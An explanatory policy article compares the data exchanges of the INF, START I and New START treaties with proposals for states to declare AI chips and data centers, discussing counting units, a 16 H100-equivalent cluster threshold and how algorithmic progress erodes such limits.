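# Arms-control data exchanges in the INF and START treaties as models for declaring AI computing hardware

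## The missile treaties and the idea of declaring AI hardware

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and the New START treaty of 2010 were nuclear weapons agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. Each required the two governments to give each other lists of the missiles and bases it covered, keep those lists up to date and let the other side's inspectors check them. A data exchange is this repeated handover of lists, and a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds, how much and where.

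Since 2023 several researchers have proposed AI agreements in which states would declare their AI chips and data centers, much as the parties to the INF and START treaties declared their missiles. This is called a compute declaration ("compute" means computing power). No treaty requires one yet. Whether the missile treaties are a good model is disputed, and the answer probably differs for different parts of the procedure.

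### The three treaties

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whatever warhead they carried. It took effect in June 1988, and by the 1991 deadline the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles. The treaty had no expiry date, but the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019 with the dispute unresolved. In *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race*, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties, counts the INF Treaty among several effective agreements that governments have recently broken, abandoned or let lapse.

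START I limited long-range, or strategic, weapons without banning them. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, months before the Soviet Union broke up, and it took effect in December 1994. Each side could keep up to 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers combined, and up to 6,000 warheads, counted under agreed rules. The treaty expired in December 2009, after its 15-year term.

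Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the successor to START I, in Prague on April 8, 2010 (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Africanews, *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires*, 2026). The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, and it expired on February 5, 2026. Its data exchange had already stopped in 2023 because Russia suspended its participation.

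### What has replaced New START

No binding agreement has replaced New START since it expired. In September 2025 the Russian government offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after expiry, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States apparently never answered before the deadline. On the day of expiry Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*). Six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the old limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*).

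Talks on a successor have been slow to start. American and Russian negotiators met in the United Arab Emirates the week the treaty expired and agreed that new talks should start quickly, according to Africanews. One obstacle was that the United States wanted to include China, which had declined to join talks in 2020. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone. The following month, a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, described a multilateral approach, which suggests that the administration may prefer one, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. By late September, talks had not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that they should have started "yesterday", since they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).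 On October 20, the Russian government still did not see the conditions for resuming its strategic dialogue with Washington, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

In November, Trump surprised many observers by pressing for discussions on nuclear reductions at a summit in Shenzhen. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) rated the prospects as low. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at the summit on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won. Neither statement commits any country to numerical limits or to a list of its weapons. As of early December 2026, the missile data exchange is therefore a past model that neither of its two former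 users is practicing.

### Why states with satellites wanted lists

The three treaties followed the same cycle. Each side first declared its treaty-accountable items, meaning the missiles, launchers, bombers and sites that it had to list or that counted toward a limit. The INF Treaty and START I recorded these data in an attached Memorandum of Understanding. Each side updated its data every six months and, between updates, sent notifications, which were formatted messages that each reported one movement or change by a set deadline. Inspectors compared what they saw at the listed sites with the list, and diplomats discussed any mismatches in a standing joint commission.

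Earlier agreements had required far less. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that under some US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties the two sides relied only on satellites, and presumably spies. A state's own satellites and other remote sensors are called its national technical means. Satellites monitor missile silos tolerably well because silos are large and fixed. They work badly for spare missiles in warehouses and for truck-mounted missiles, which spend their days in garages and were the main subject of the INF Treaty. They also cannot count the warheads under a nose cone.

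A declaration changes what a single satellite sighting can prove. Suppose an analyst spots one missile in a photograph of a remote depot. Without a list of declared sites, the photograph shows only that the other side has missiles, which was already known. If there is a list and it leaves out the depot, the same photograph is evidence of a violation. A cheating state would also have to keep its false list consistent for years with every later update and with whatever inspectors find.

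Because the exchange of lists was suspended, American officials could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, a judgment quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

Baker reviewed how well these systems caught cheating and found no known major failure in the INF, START I and New START systems, although a perfectly hidden arsenal would not appear in that record. At least one serious attempt at a violation, the development of a banned type of missile, was detected, but detection did not save the INF Treaty. Baker also found that weaker systems did fail. Early inspections of civilian nuclear programs concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, a mistake that could easily recur in a data exchange for AI chips.

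### Chips, clusters and why the proposals start there

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centers. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is the use of the finished model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, linked by a fast network into a cluster so that they can work on one task. A data center is the building that supplies power and cooling, and it may hold one cluster, several, or only ordinary computers with no AI chips.

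Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a data-center GPU introduced in 2022. The example throughout is an imaginary data center, Site A, which holds 100,800 AI chips in 1,400 racks of 72. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Site A has a capacity of 252,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips are easier to list than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects. Anyone who has a copy of a trained model can make another, and a researcher can carry an improved algorithm in their head. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, bases its model treaty on the physical nature of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,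 2025) contains the draft. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, frontier development needs thousands of them, and few companies are in their supply chain.

The draft would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

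Some rough arithmetic connects the limit on chips to the limit on training:

- An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Assume that it achieves 40% of this in practice, or 4 × 10^14.
- Sixteen of them then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, and would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24.
- Site A would perform about 10^20 operations per second and reach the same total in under three hours.

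A state that knows where the large clusters are knows where a prohibited training run could be completed in a useful amount of time, even if it knows nothing about the software. The weakness is that the danger associated with a given number of training operations changes over time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at a given scale rapidly become more capable as algorithms and data improve. Their draft therefore also restricts AI research, but a list of chips does not help verify compliance with those restrictions.

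### Who has proposed compute declarations, and what governments have done

The proposals differ in what a state would declare. Baker considers rules on large-scale training that inspectors would verify through mechanisms built into the chips, with states disclosing where their data centers are. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to locate existing chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence and inspections, and then to track new chips from the factory. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a narrower case in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records under national law, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. This arrangement is meant to provide warning, and both sides could continue developing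 AI without accepting a cap.

Governments have done far less than this. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes what the United States and China arranged in September 2026, around Xi's visit to the White House. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a further exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about SI incidents. China was less specific, saying that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI". Lonergan classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement and restrains neither country's AI work.

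The Shenzhen talks in November changed little about this. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A channel for reporting incidents resembles a treaty notification in some ways, but a notification under New START referred to an item on a list that both sides held, and the US and China have no such list for AI.

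### The dispute over the analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, and many don't concern verification. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples, including a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons's criticism mainly concerns safety, who holds command, and the framing of AI development as a race. Someone could accept all of it and still want to model AI hardware declarations on the missile treaties' data exchanges.

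Baker makes the most careful case for copying the missile treaties. He lists the obstacles that AI verification would face and asks, for each, whether nuclear arms control ever overcame one at least as bad. Secrecy is one obstacle, since a state might have to disclose where its data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations put the direct costs of inspection below or near those that states already accept for civilian nuclear inspections. AI also has no verification tradition to build on, but missiles had none at first either, and the two powers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the more important long-range ones.

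The conclusion holds only "with certain preparations". The largest is a secure and affordable way to inspect a chip's use without exposing the user's data, which still needed research in 2023. Baker also concedes that states will probably pay less for verification as long as they rank AI low among their security problems. Scher and colleagues also discuss precedents from existing agreements alongside their draft text, but say that the political will for their treaty does not exist today.

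The best-known objectors are Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Christopher LaRoche, a fellow there. In a passage that Gibbons quotes from their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy, they argue that nothing in the nuclear world is like the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. They add in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

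Panda made the hardware part of the objection in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), under the motto "fissile material is not compute". Physics largely determines how much enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so inspectors know what quantity to worry about. No comparable figure exists for chips, because data, training methods and system design also matter. Another difference is that private firms develop, make and distribute compute, while states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs.

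Private ownership is a greater obstacle to using the missile treaties as a model than the lack of a natural threshold. The lack of a threshold is a serious problem for anyone who wants to imitate civilian nuclear inspections, which are designed around a dangerous quantity, but the missile treaties had no natural threshold either. Negotiators bargained their way to the limit of 1,550 warheads, which has no basis in physics. A Soviet general could order a missile base to open its doors, whereas a government that wants to declare Site A must first require a company, and perhaps that company's tenants and suppliers, to tell it what is there.

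In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) regard verification as one of the areas where the nuclear analogy offers guidance, but they complain that AI writers often conflate two kinds of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out what they call intra-state verification, which checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry is not diverting material to weapons. Arms control treaties use inter-state verification, in which rival governments check each other against negotiated limits.

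The complaint is fair, though a compute declaration may need both the missile treaties and IAEA inspections as models. Like the INF Treaty, it would be a promise between rival states, but it would cover goods held mostly by civilian industry, like the nuclear material that the IAEA inspects. The missile treaties offer a format for the exchange between governments but little guidance on how a government gets truthful figures from its own companies.

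Another doubt is whether states would want to declare their hardware. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other, while a lead in AI might turn into a lasting monopoly. A state that expects to win such a monopoly gains little from warning its rival, and better verification will not make it want to. Panda and McKeon likewise judge that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. This seems right. The missile treaties can show how two reluctant rivals with an interest in an agreement might keep an honest list, but not whether the United States and China have enough interest in one.

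The first practical difference for anyone drafting such a list is scale. Site A alone has 144 times as many chips as the number of deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side.

| | Missiles under the treaties | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side under New START's expired limit | Many millions worldwide; 100,800 in Site A |
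| Owner | The state | Mostly private companies, some of which rent out their capacity |
| Use | Military | Commercial, scientific and military, often on the same type of chip |
| Lifetime | Decades; the US Minuteman III entered service in 1970 | Roughly five or six years in large cloud companies' accounts |
| Visibility | Satellites see silos well, but mobile and stored missiles poorly | Satellites see large data centers and their power supply, but not the chips inside or a 16-chip cluster in an office |

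## Deciding what to count and where to set the threshold

Before two governments exchange lists, they have to agree on what each entry stands for. That choice determines what a satellite or an inspector can check, and how a state could lower its reported total without giving up anything useful. The INF Treaty, START I and New START each counted something different. For AI hardware, there are at least five plausible things to count.

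### What the missile treaties counted

Deciding what to count was easiest under the INF Treaty. It banned every missile in its range class, so negotiators did not have to decide how much one missile was worth compared with another. The treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* listed 689 intermediate-range missiles for the United States and 826 for the Soviet Union as of November 1, 1987, including those in storage. It also listed launchers, full-size dummy missiles for training, "support equipment" (unique vehicles and mobile gear that served the missiles) and "support structures" (unique fixed buildings). The entry for Postavy, a Soviet base for the SS-20 missile, shows nine missiles, nine launchers, nine launch canisters and nine fixed structures for launchers.

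The extra categories probably made cheating harder, since anyone hiding a missile would have to hide its equipment too. The word "unique" kept ordinary trucks and sheds off the list. The count was a poor measure of military strength because an SS-20 with three warheads and an American Pershing II with one each counted as one missile. That mattered little, since both sides were going to destroy all of them.

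Because satellites cannot count warheads, START I assigned a fixed number of them to each type of missile. Both sides assumed that every launcher held a missile and that every missile carried its type's full number. The total for missiles was then a multiplication:

declared warheads = (launchers of type 1 × warheads per missile of type 1) + (launchers of type 2 × warheads per missile of type 2) + …

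Anyone who could count silos and submarine launch tubes from space could check the result. The number of warheads assigned to a new type of missile was normally the largest number of reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) that a state had flight-tested on it. If a missile went through the maneuver for releasing a reentry vehicle during a test, that counted toward the number even if nothing was released.

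Assuming that every launcher was full meant counting some weapons that did not exist. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) cites four American submarines that the navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. Because their launch compartments were still in place, each submarine still counted as carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 nonexistent warheads to the count. A hundred empty American silos also stayed in the count.

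For bombers, by contrast, the counting rules understated the number of weapons they could carry. An American bomber that could carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, and a Soviet one that could carry 16 counted as eight. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

New START dropped the fixed warhead numbers for missiles and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each one. This was more accurate, but satellites could no longer check the count. Instead, each side declared its own total, and up to ten times a year the other side could visit a base, receive a list of the load on every missile there, and pick one at random to inspect. The same rule would have given zero for bombers, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on them from day to day, so the negotiators settled on one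 warhead per bomber. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's explanation of the treaty for the Senate, argues that this discount is justified because bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike. It also describes "warhead" as a unit of account, and that description fits all of these numbers.

### Weapons with a second use

A heavy bomber can also drop conventional bombs, and the first stage of a long-range missile can also lift a satellite. START I handled these dual uses mostly by presumption. Once a state had tested or deployed one missile of a type to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. If a state stored its missiles in pieces, each first stage counted as a whole missile, so a satellite launcher that used an old missile's first stage still counted. Under New START, a silo at a space launch site counted toward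 the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, but not toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Open pads for space rockets counted toward neither limit.

A country could remove a bomber from the count only by altering it in a way the other side could see. The American B-1 no longer carried nuclear weapons, but it still counted under START I because the air force had never put it through the treaty's conversion procedure. New START let the United States remove the whole type after converting every aircraft, giving each a distinguishing feature and showing Russia the result once. The B-52 was harder because only some of the fleet would change roles. The conventional aircraft had to look different from the nuclear ones and, unless the two sides agreed otherwise, use separate bases. Conventional warheads on long-range missiles counted as if they were nuclear. Russia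 had wanted to ban them, but the United States refused.

These solutions relied on physical changes that were slow to make and slow to reverse. AI chips can replace one another and move between uses without any physical change. A chip that answers customers' questions in the morning can train a new model in the afternoon. This pushes a drafter toward START I's presumption, under which anything capable of the restricted use counts as if it were in that use. Scher and colleagues take this approach in the MIRI draft agreement. They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their test is whether someone could configure a set of chips to train or run AI models.

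The drawback is a large overcount, since much of the hardware on the list will only ever run finished models. The nearest equivalent to converting a bomber would be replacing a cluster's fast network cables with slow ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so this change could confine the cluster to inference. But technicians can reinstall fast cables far more easily than they can rebuild a bomber's weapons bay, so such a conversion would deserve less trust.

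### Five candidate units

**The chip** is the obvious unit to start with because it is a manufactured object with a maker and a buyer. Resale does not change the chip, although the list has to be updated to show its new owner. Cloud rental raises the question of which country should report it. The INF data listed American missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium as American. The chips in Site A might be owned by an American company, located in Norway and rented by a customer in India. The MIRI draft makes the state with jurisdiction over the site responsible for reporting them, which is probably right, since that state can give inspectors access. A count of chips alone is also a poor measure of computing power when one model is several times as fast as another.

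**The cluster** is closer to what matters for training a leading model. But its boundary depends on cabling, so Site A's operator could split one cluster into two over a weekend, or link it by fiber to another building. One cluster may also serve hundreds of tenants, and one tenant may rent parts of several clusters.

**The building** is the easiest unit to find but the least informative. Site A counts as one building whether it holds 100,800 AI chips or none. Counting it is useful for identifying a location, much like counting a missile base.

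**Electrical power** is comparable to throw-weight, which START I limited alongside warheads. The treaty capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, roughly the load they could lift, at 3,600 metric tons, whatever they carried. Power similarly limits what a data center can do, regardless of who owns or rents the chips. If each rack in Site A draws 130 kilowatts, the 1,400 racks need 182 megawatts before cooling. But other computing uses electricity too, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt, so the same limit in megawatts would allow more computing each time the operator upgraded its hardware.

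Most proposed treaties would restrict **training runs**. If the unit declared is the run, a switch from inference to training has to be reported, whereas a list of hardware would not show it. New chip designs also matter less, because runs are measured by the number of operations. But a developer can divide a run among several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole, and because a run is an event inside a machine, an undeclared one leaves no object that a satellite could photograph.

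| Unit | Resale | Cloud rental | Switch from inference to training | New chip designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Entry must follow the chip | Owner, host and user may be in different countries | Not visible | Needs a conversion factor for each type |
| Cluster | Small sales barely matter | Tenants and clusters do not match up | Not visible, but the list shows where large runs are possible | Needs conversion factors and a network test |
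| Building | Count stays the same even if the chips leave | No effect | Not visible | Same count, much more capacity |
| Electrical power | Demand moves with the chips | No effect | At most a change in the pattern of use | More computing per megawatt |
| Training run | No effect | Developer can split a run among providers | This is the declared event | Little effect |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes another unit, the GPU-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Each company would log all its computing by chip type and purpose, then publish the shares. In the paper's example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. Counting GPU-hours registers changes in how chips are used, but it depends on the company's own logs. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify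 a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

No single unit meets all the criteria, but the most workable entry is probably a cluster at a named building, with the number of chips of each type, as the INF data listed missiles and launchers by base. Power figures could serve as a cross-check, and states could report training runs separately.

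Whatever the unit, its definition should describe what the object can do rather than how current models are built. New START defined a mobile launcher as a missile-raising mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Because a railway car is not self-propelled, critics asked whether missiles on trains would escape the limits. The counterargument, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, was that the treaty elsewhere defined a launcher more broadly, as any device for launching a long-range missile. Russia had already retired its missile trains, so the dispute stayed theoretical. A definition of AI chips would probably be tested more often, because chip designers release new products far more often than anyone invents a new way to carry a missile.

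### The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents

Since nobody can list every processor in the world, a compute declaration needs a minimum size. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a set of chips is over the line if it exceeds what 16 H100s have in either of two respects:

- **Speed:** 16 × 989 trillion = 15,824 trillion operations per second, in the 16-bit number format called FP16.
- **Memory:** 16 × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes on the chips themselves.

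The memory test matters for chips with an unusual ratio of memory to speed. If a chip had half an H100's speed and twice its memory, the speed test alone would allow 32 of them outside the list, but the memory test would allow only eight. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to make it harder for developers to spread one training run over many small, undeclared sites.

The draft also has to define which chips belong together. They form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Any one of these is enough. The bandwidth figure is higher than ordinary internet connections outside data centers provide, so a household would not cross it by accident. Some cases show how the definition works:

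- Two servers with eight H100s each, in one office, make exactly 16 and stay off the list.
- Three such servers in one building make 24 and go on it, even with no cable between them.
- If the third server is in another city on a 10-gigabit link, the three count together only when they work on the same job. An inspector could not tell this from the hardware.
- A dealer's warehouse with 17 boxed H100s is over the line, on a literal reading, although nothing is plugged in.

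Why 16? The draft's limits on training runs supply most of the answer. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate in an 8-bit format, which doubles an H100's speed, and that they achieve half of their theoretical maximum:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, an owner of 16 undeclared H100s could perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring, in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24, the level at which the draft prohibits training altogether, would take two years. (The five years calculated earlier for the same run assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of the maximum.)

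A third limit in the draft fits the hardware threshold less well. Developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download, so the draft forbids using more than 10^23 operations to train existing models further. Someone with sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, could reach that limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues consider it possible to halve the threshold to eight, but reaching the limit would still take only about five months. They are reluctant to start lower than 16 because small clusters are hard to find and because a threshold of 16 would affect very few private individuals.

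### Site A in H100-equivalents

At the assumed 2.5 times an H100's speed, each chip in Site A performs 2,472.5 trillion FP16 operations per second. The arithmetic is then short:

- The site: 100,800 × 2,472.5 ÷ 989 = 252,000 H100-equivalents, or 15,750 times the threshold.
- One rack: 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100-equivalents, or about 11 times the threshold.
- Loose chips: six make 15 H100-equivalents and stay below the line, while seven make 17.5 and cross it.

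This is an attribution rule like START I's. Every chip of a given type counts at its rated speed, whether it is busy, idle or badly connected. Broken chips count too, because the draft treats them as working until officials certify their destruction. START I treated empty silos the same way. The rule also has the same advantage as START I's, since an inspector who knows the chip type and the number of racks can recompute the total without seeing what the chips are doing.

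The draft's definition of an H100-equivalent is also ambiguous. It can mean either 989 trillion FP16 operations per second or a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number (989 × 16). The two agree for an H100, but they can differ for other chips. If Site A's chips also have a 4-bit format in which they run six times as fast as in FP16, their processing performance is 2,472.5 × 16 = 39,560 in FP16 but 14,835 × 4 = 59,340 in the 4-bit format. By the second figure, each chip counts as 3.75 H100s, and Site A has 378,000 H100-equivalents instead of 252,000. One government could honestly declare the lower total while its rival calculated the higher one. The treaties' parties avoided this problem for missiles by writing the number for each existing type into the agreed data. A table with an agreed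 value for each type of chip would do the same, as long as somebody added new models promptly.

### How improving algorithms erode a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of training operations needed to reach a given capability. It puts the test results of 179 models on a single scale of capability. Using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes, it estimates that capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training operations. The leading models gained another 0.297 points a year beyond what increased computing accounted for. Together, these figures imply that a given capability took about a sixth as many operations each year as the year before, since e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

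The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving, depending on the model family. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. The table shows how signatories would have to change the MIRI draft's limits at these rates for each limit to keep representing the same capability.

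| Yearly saving | Prohibition of 10^24 operations, after two years | Cluster threshold of 16, after one year | Cluster threshold of 16, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end) | 10^24 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 50 times (high end) | 4 × 10^20 | 0.3 | Less than 0.01 |

Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their prohibition a little below the compute used to train strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 operations) and DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24), partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. A year has passed since they published the draft. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would now match what took 3 × 10^24 then, or 6 × 10^24 if they improve sixfold. The buffer has probably gone already, and no government has yet considered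 signing.

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 may miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported a California law, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

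In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have taken more.

The figures weaken the case for a training-run threshold more than the case for a list of clusters. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 13,000 H100s, and 16 H100s would need two centuries. Frontier training therefore still happens on hardware that a declaration would include. But 13,000 H100-equivalents is only about 5% of Site A, so a single tenant could rent enough for a frontier run without standing out among the others. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource"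 for AI research, which includes many experiments besides the final training run. A record of who has large stocks of chips would stay useful even if no one could agree on which runs are dangerous.

Small clusters may also benefit less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If Davidson's pattern is general, a limit of 10^22 operations erodes more slowly than one of 10^26. However, Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on the output of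 larger ones. Such training lets a small run benefit from the computation already spent on a large one, which may matter more than any new algorithm to someone with 16 undeclared chips.

### What it costs to revise a threshold

The usual reply is that thresholds can change. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits or the cluster size for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. A council on which the United States and China each have a veto would decide what happened after that. This flexibility is clearly better than a number fixed for decades, but every use of it has drawbacks.

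If the cluster threshold fell from 16 to eight H100-equivalents, everyone with a cluster between those sizes would be breaking the law unless they reported it in time, and governments are least likely to know about the owners of small clusters. A revision also does nothing about models that developers trained under the old limit, since copies of them will already exist. A veto over revisions favors whichever side prefers the current number. New START's limits stayed the same throughout the treaty, and the change from counting attributed warheads to counting actual ones required a new treaty.

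The parties would also be negotiating with poor data. An automatic yearly reduction would avoid repeated votes, but the two sides would first have to agree on a rate, and published estimates range from one to fifty. Companies hold most of the better figures, but they usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan discusses an alternative that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in November, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It automatically accounts for better algorithms, but it misses what models learn in the later stage of reinforcement learning, and no one can determine it by inspecting a building or a rack of chips.

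A more promising way to limit revisions is to set separate thresholds for declaring hardware and for prohibiting its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the amount of monitored computing must either expand over time or "begin large". If states declared more hardware at the outset than they needed to restrict, they could tighten the rules on training several times without compiling a new inventory. Owners who pose little risk would have more paperwork in the first years, and some would object.

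Even this only postpones the problem. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, one H100 could do what 16 do today in about two and a half years. If it fell sixfold, that would take about 19 months. Scher and colleagues concede that, if such trends continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centers would not be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

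## Compiling the first declaration

Once negotiators have settled what counts, each government has to compile its list. The United States and the Soviet Union did this before they signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987, using data that described their forces on November 1. Each side therefore knew what the other claimed to own before it accepted any obligation. Under the MIRI draft, the lists could arrive up to 120 days after the agreement takes effect, so a government would have to join without knowing whether its rival's declaration would be believable.

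### The INF list, field by field

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* opens with 12 definitions, most of them for sites with different functions, such as factories, repair shops, depots and test ranges. It then gives national totals. Missiles at operating bases counted as "deployed" and all others as "non-deployed".

| November 1, 1987 | United States | Soviet Union |
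|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, non-deployed | 260 | 356 |
| Intermediate-range launchers | 282 | 608 |
| Shorter-range missiles, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range missiles, non-deployed | 178 | 539 |
| Shorter-range launchers | 1 | 237 |
| Missiles tested but never deployed | 0 | 84 |

The longest part of the MOU breaks these totals down by location. Until it was destroyed, each missile was allowed only in a deployment area, at an operating base, at a support facility or in transit. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), which includes the State Department's commentary for the Senate, explains that the negotiators organized the data by these same categories.

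Deployment areas existed because the launchers were mobile. Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus, had six missiles and a surrounding deployment area of roughly 1,700 square kilometers, defined by four listed corners. The MOU gives the positions of operating bases to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, or about 30 meters. It gives the positions of most depots and training sites only to the nearest minute, which is nearly two kilometers of latitude.

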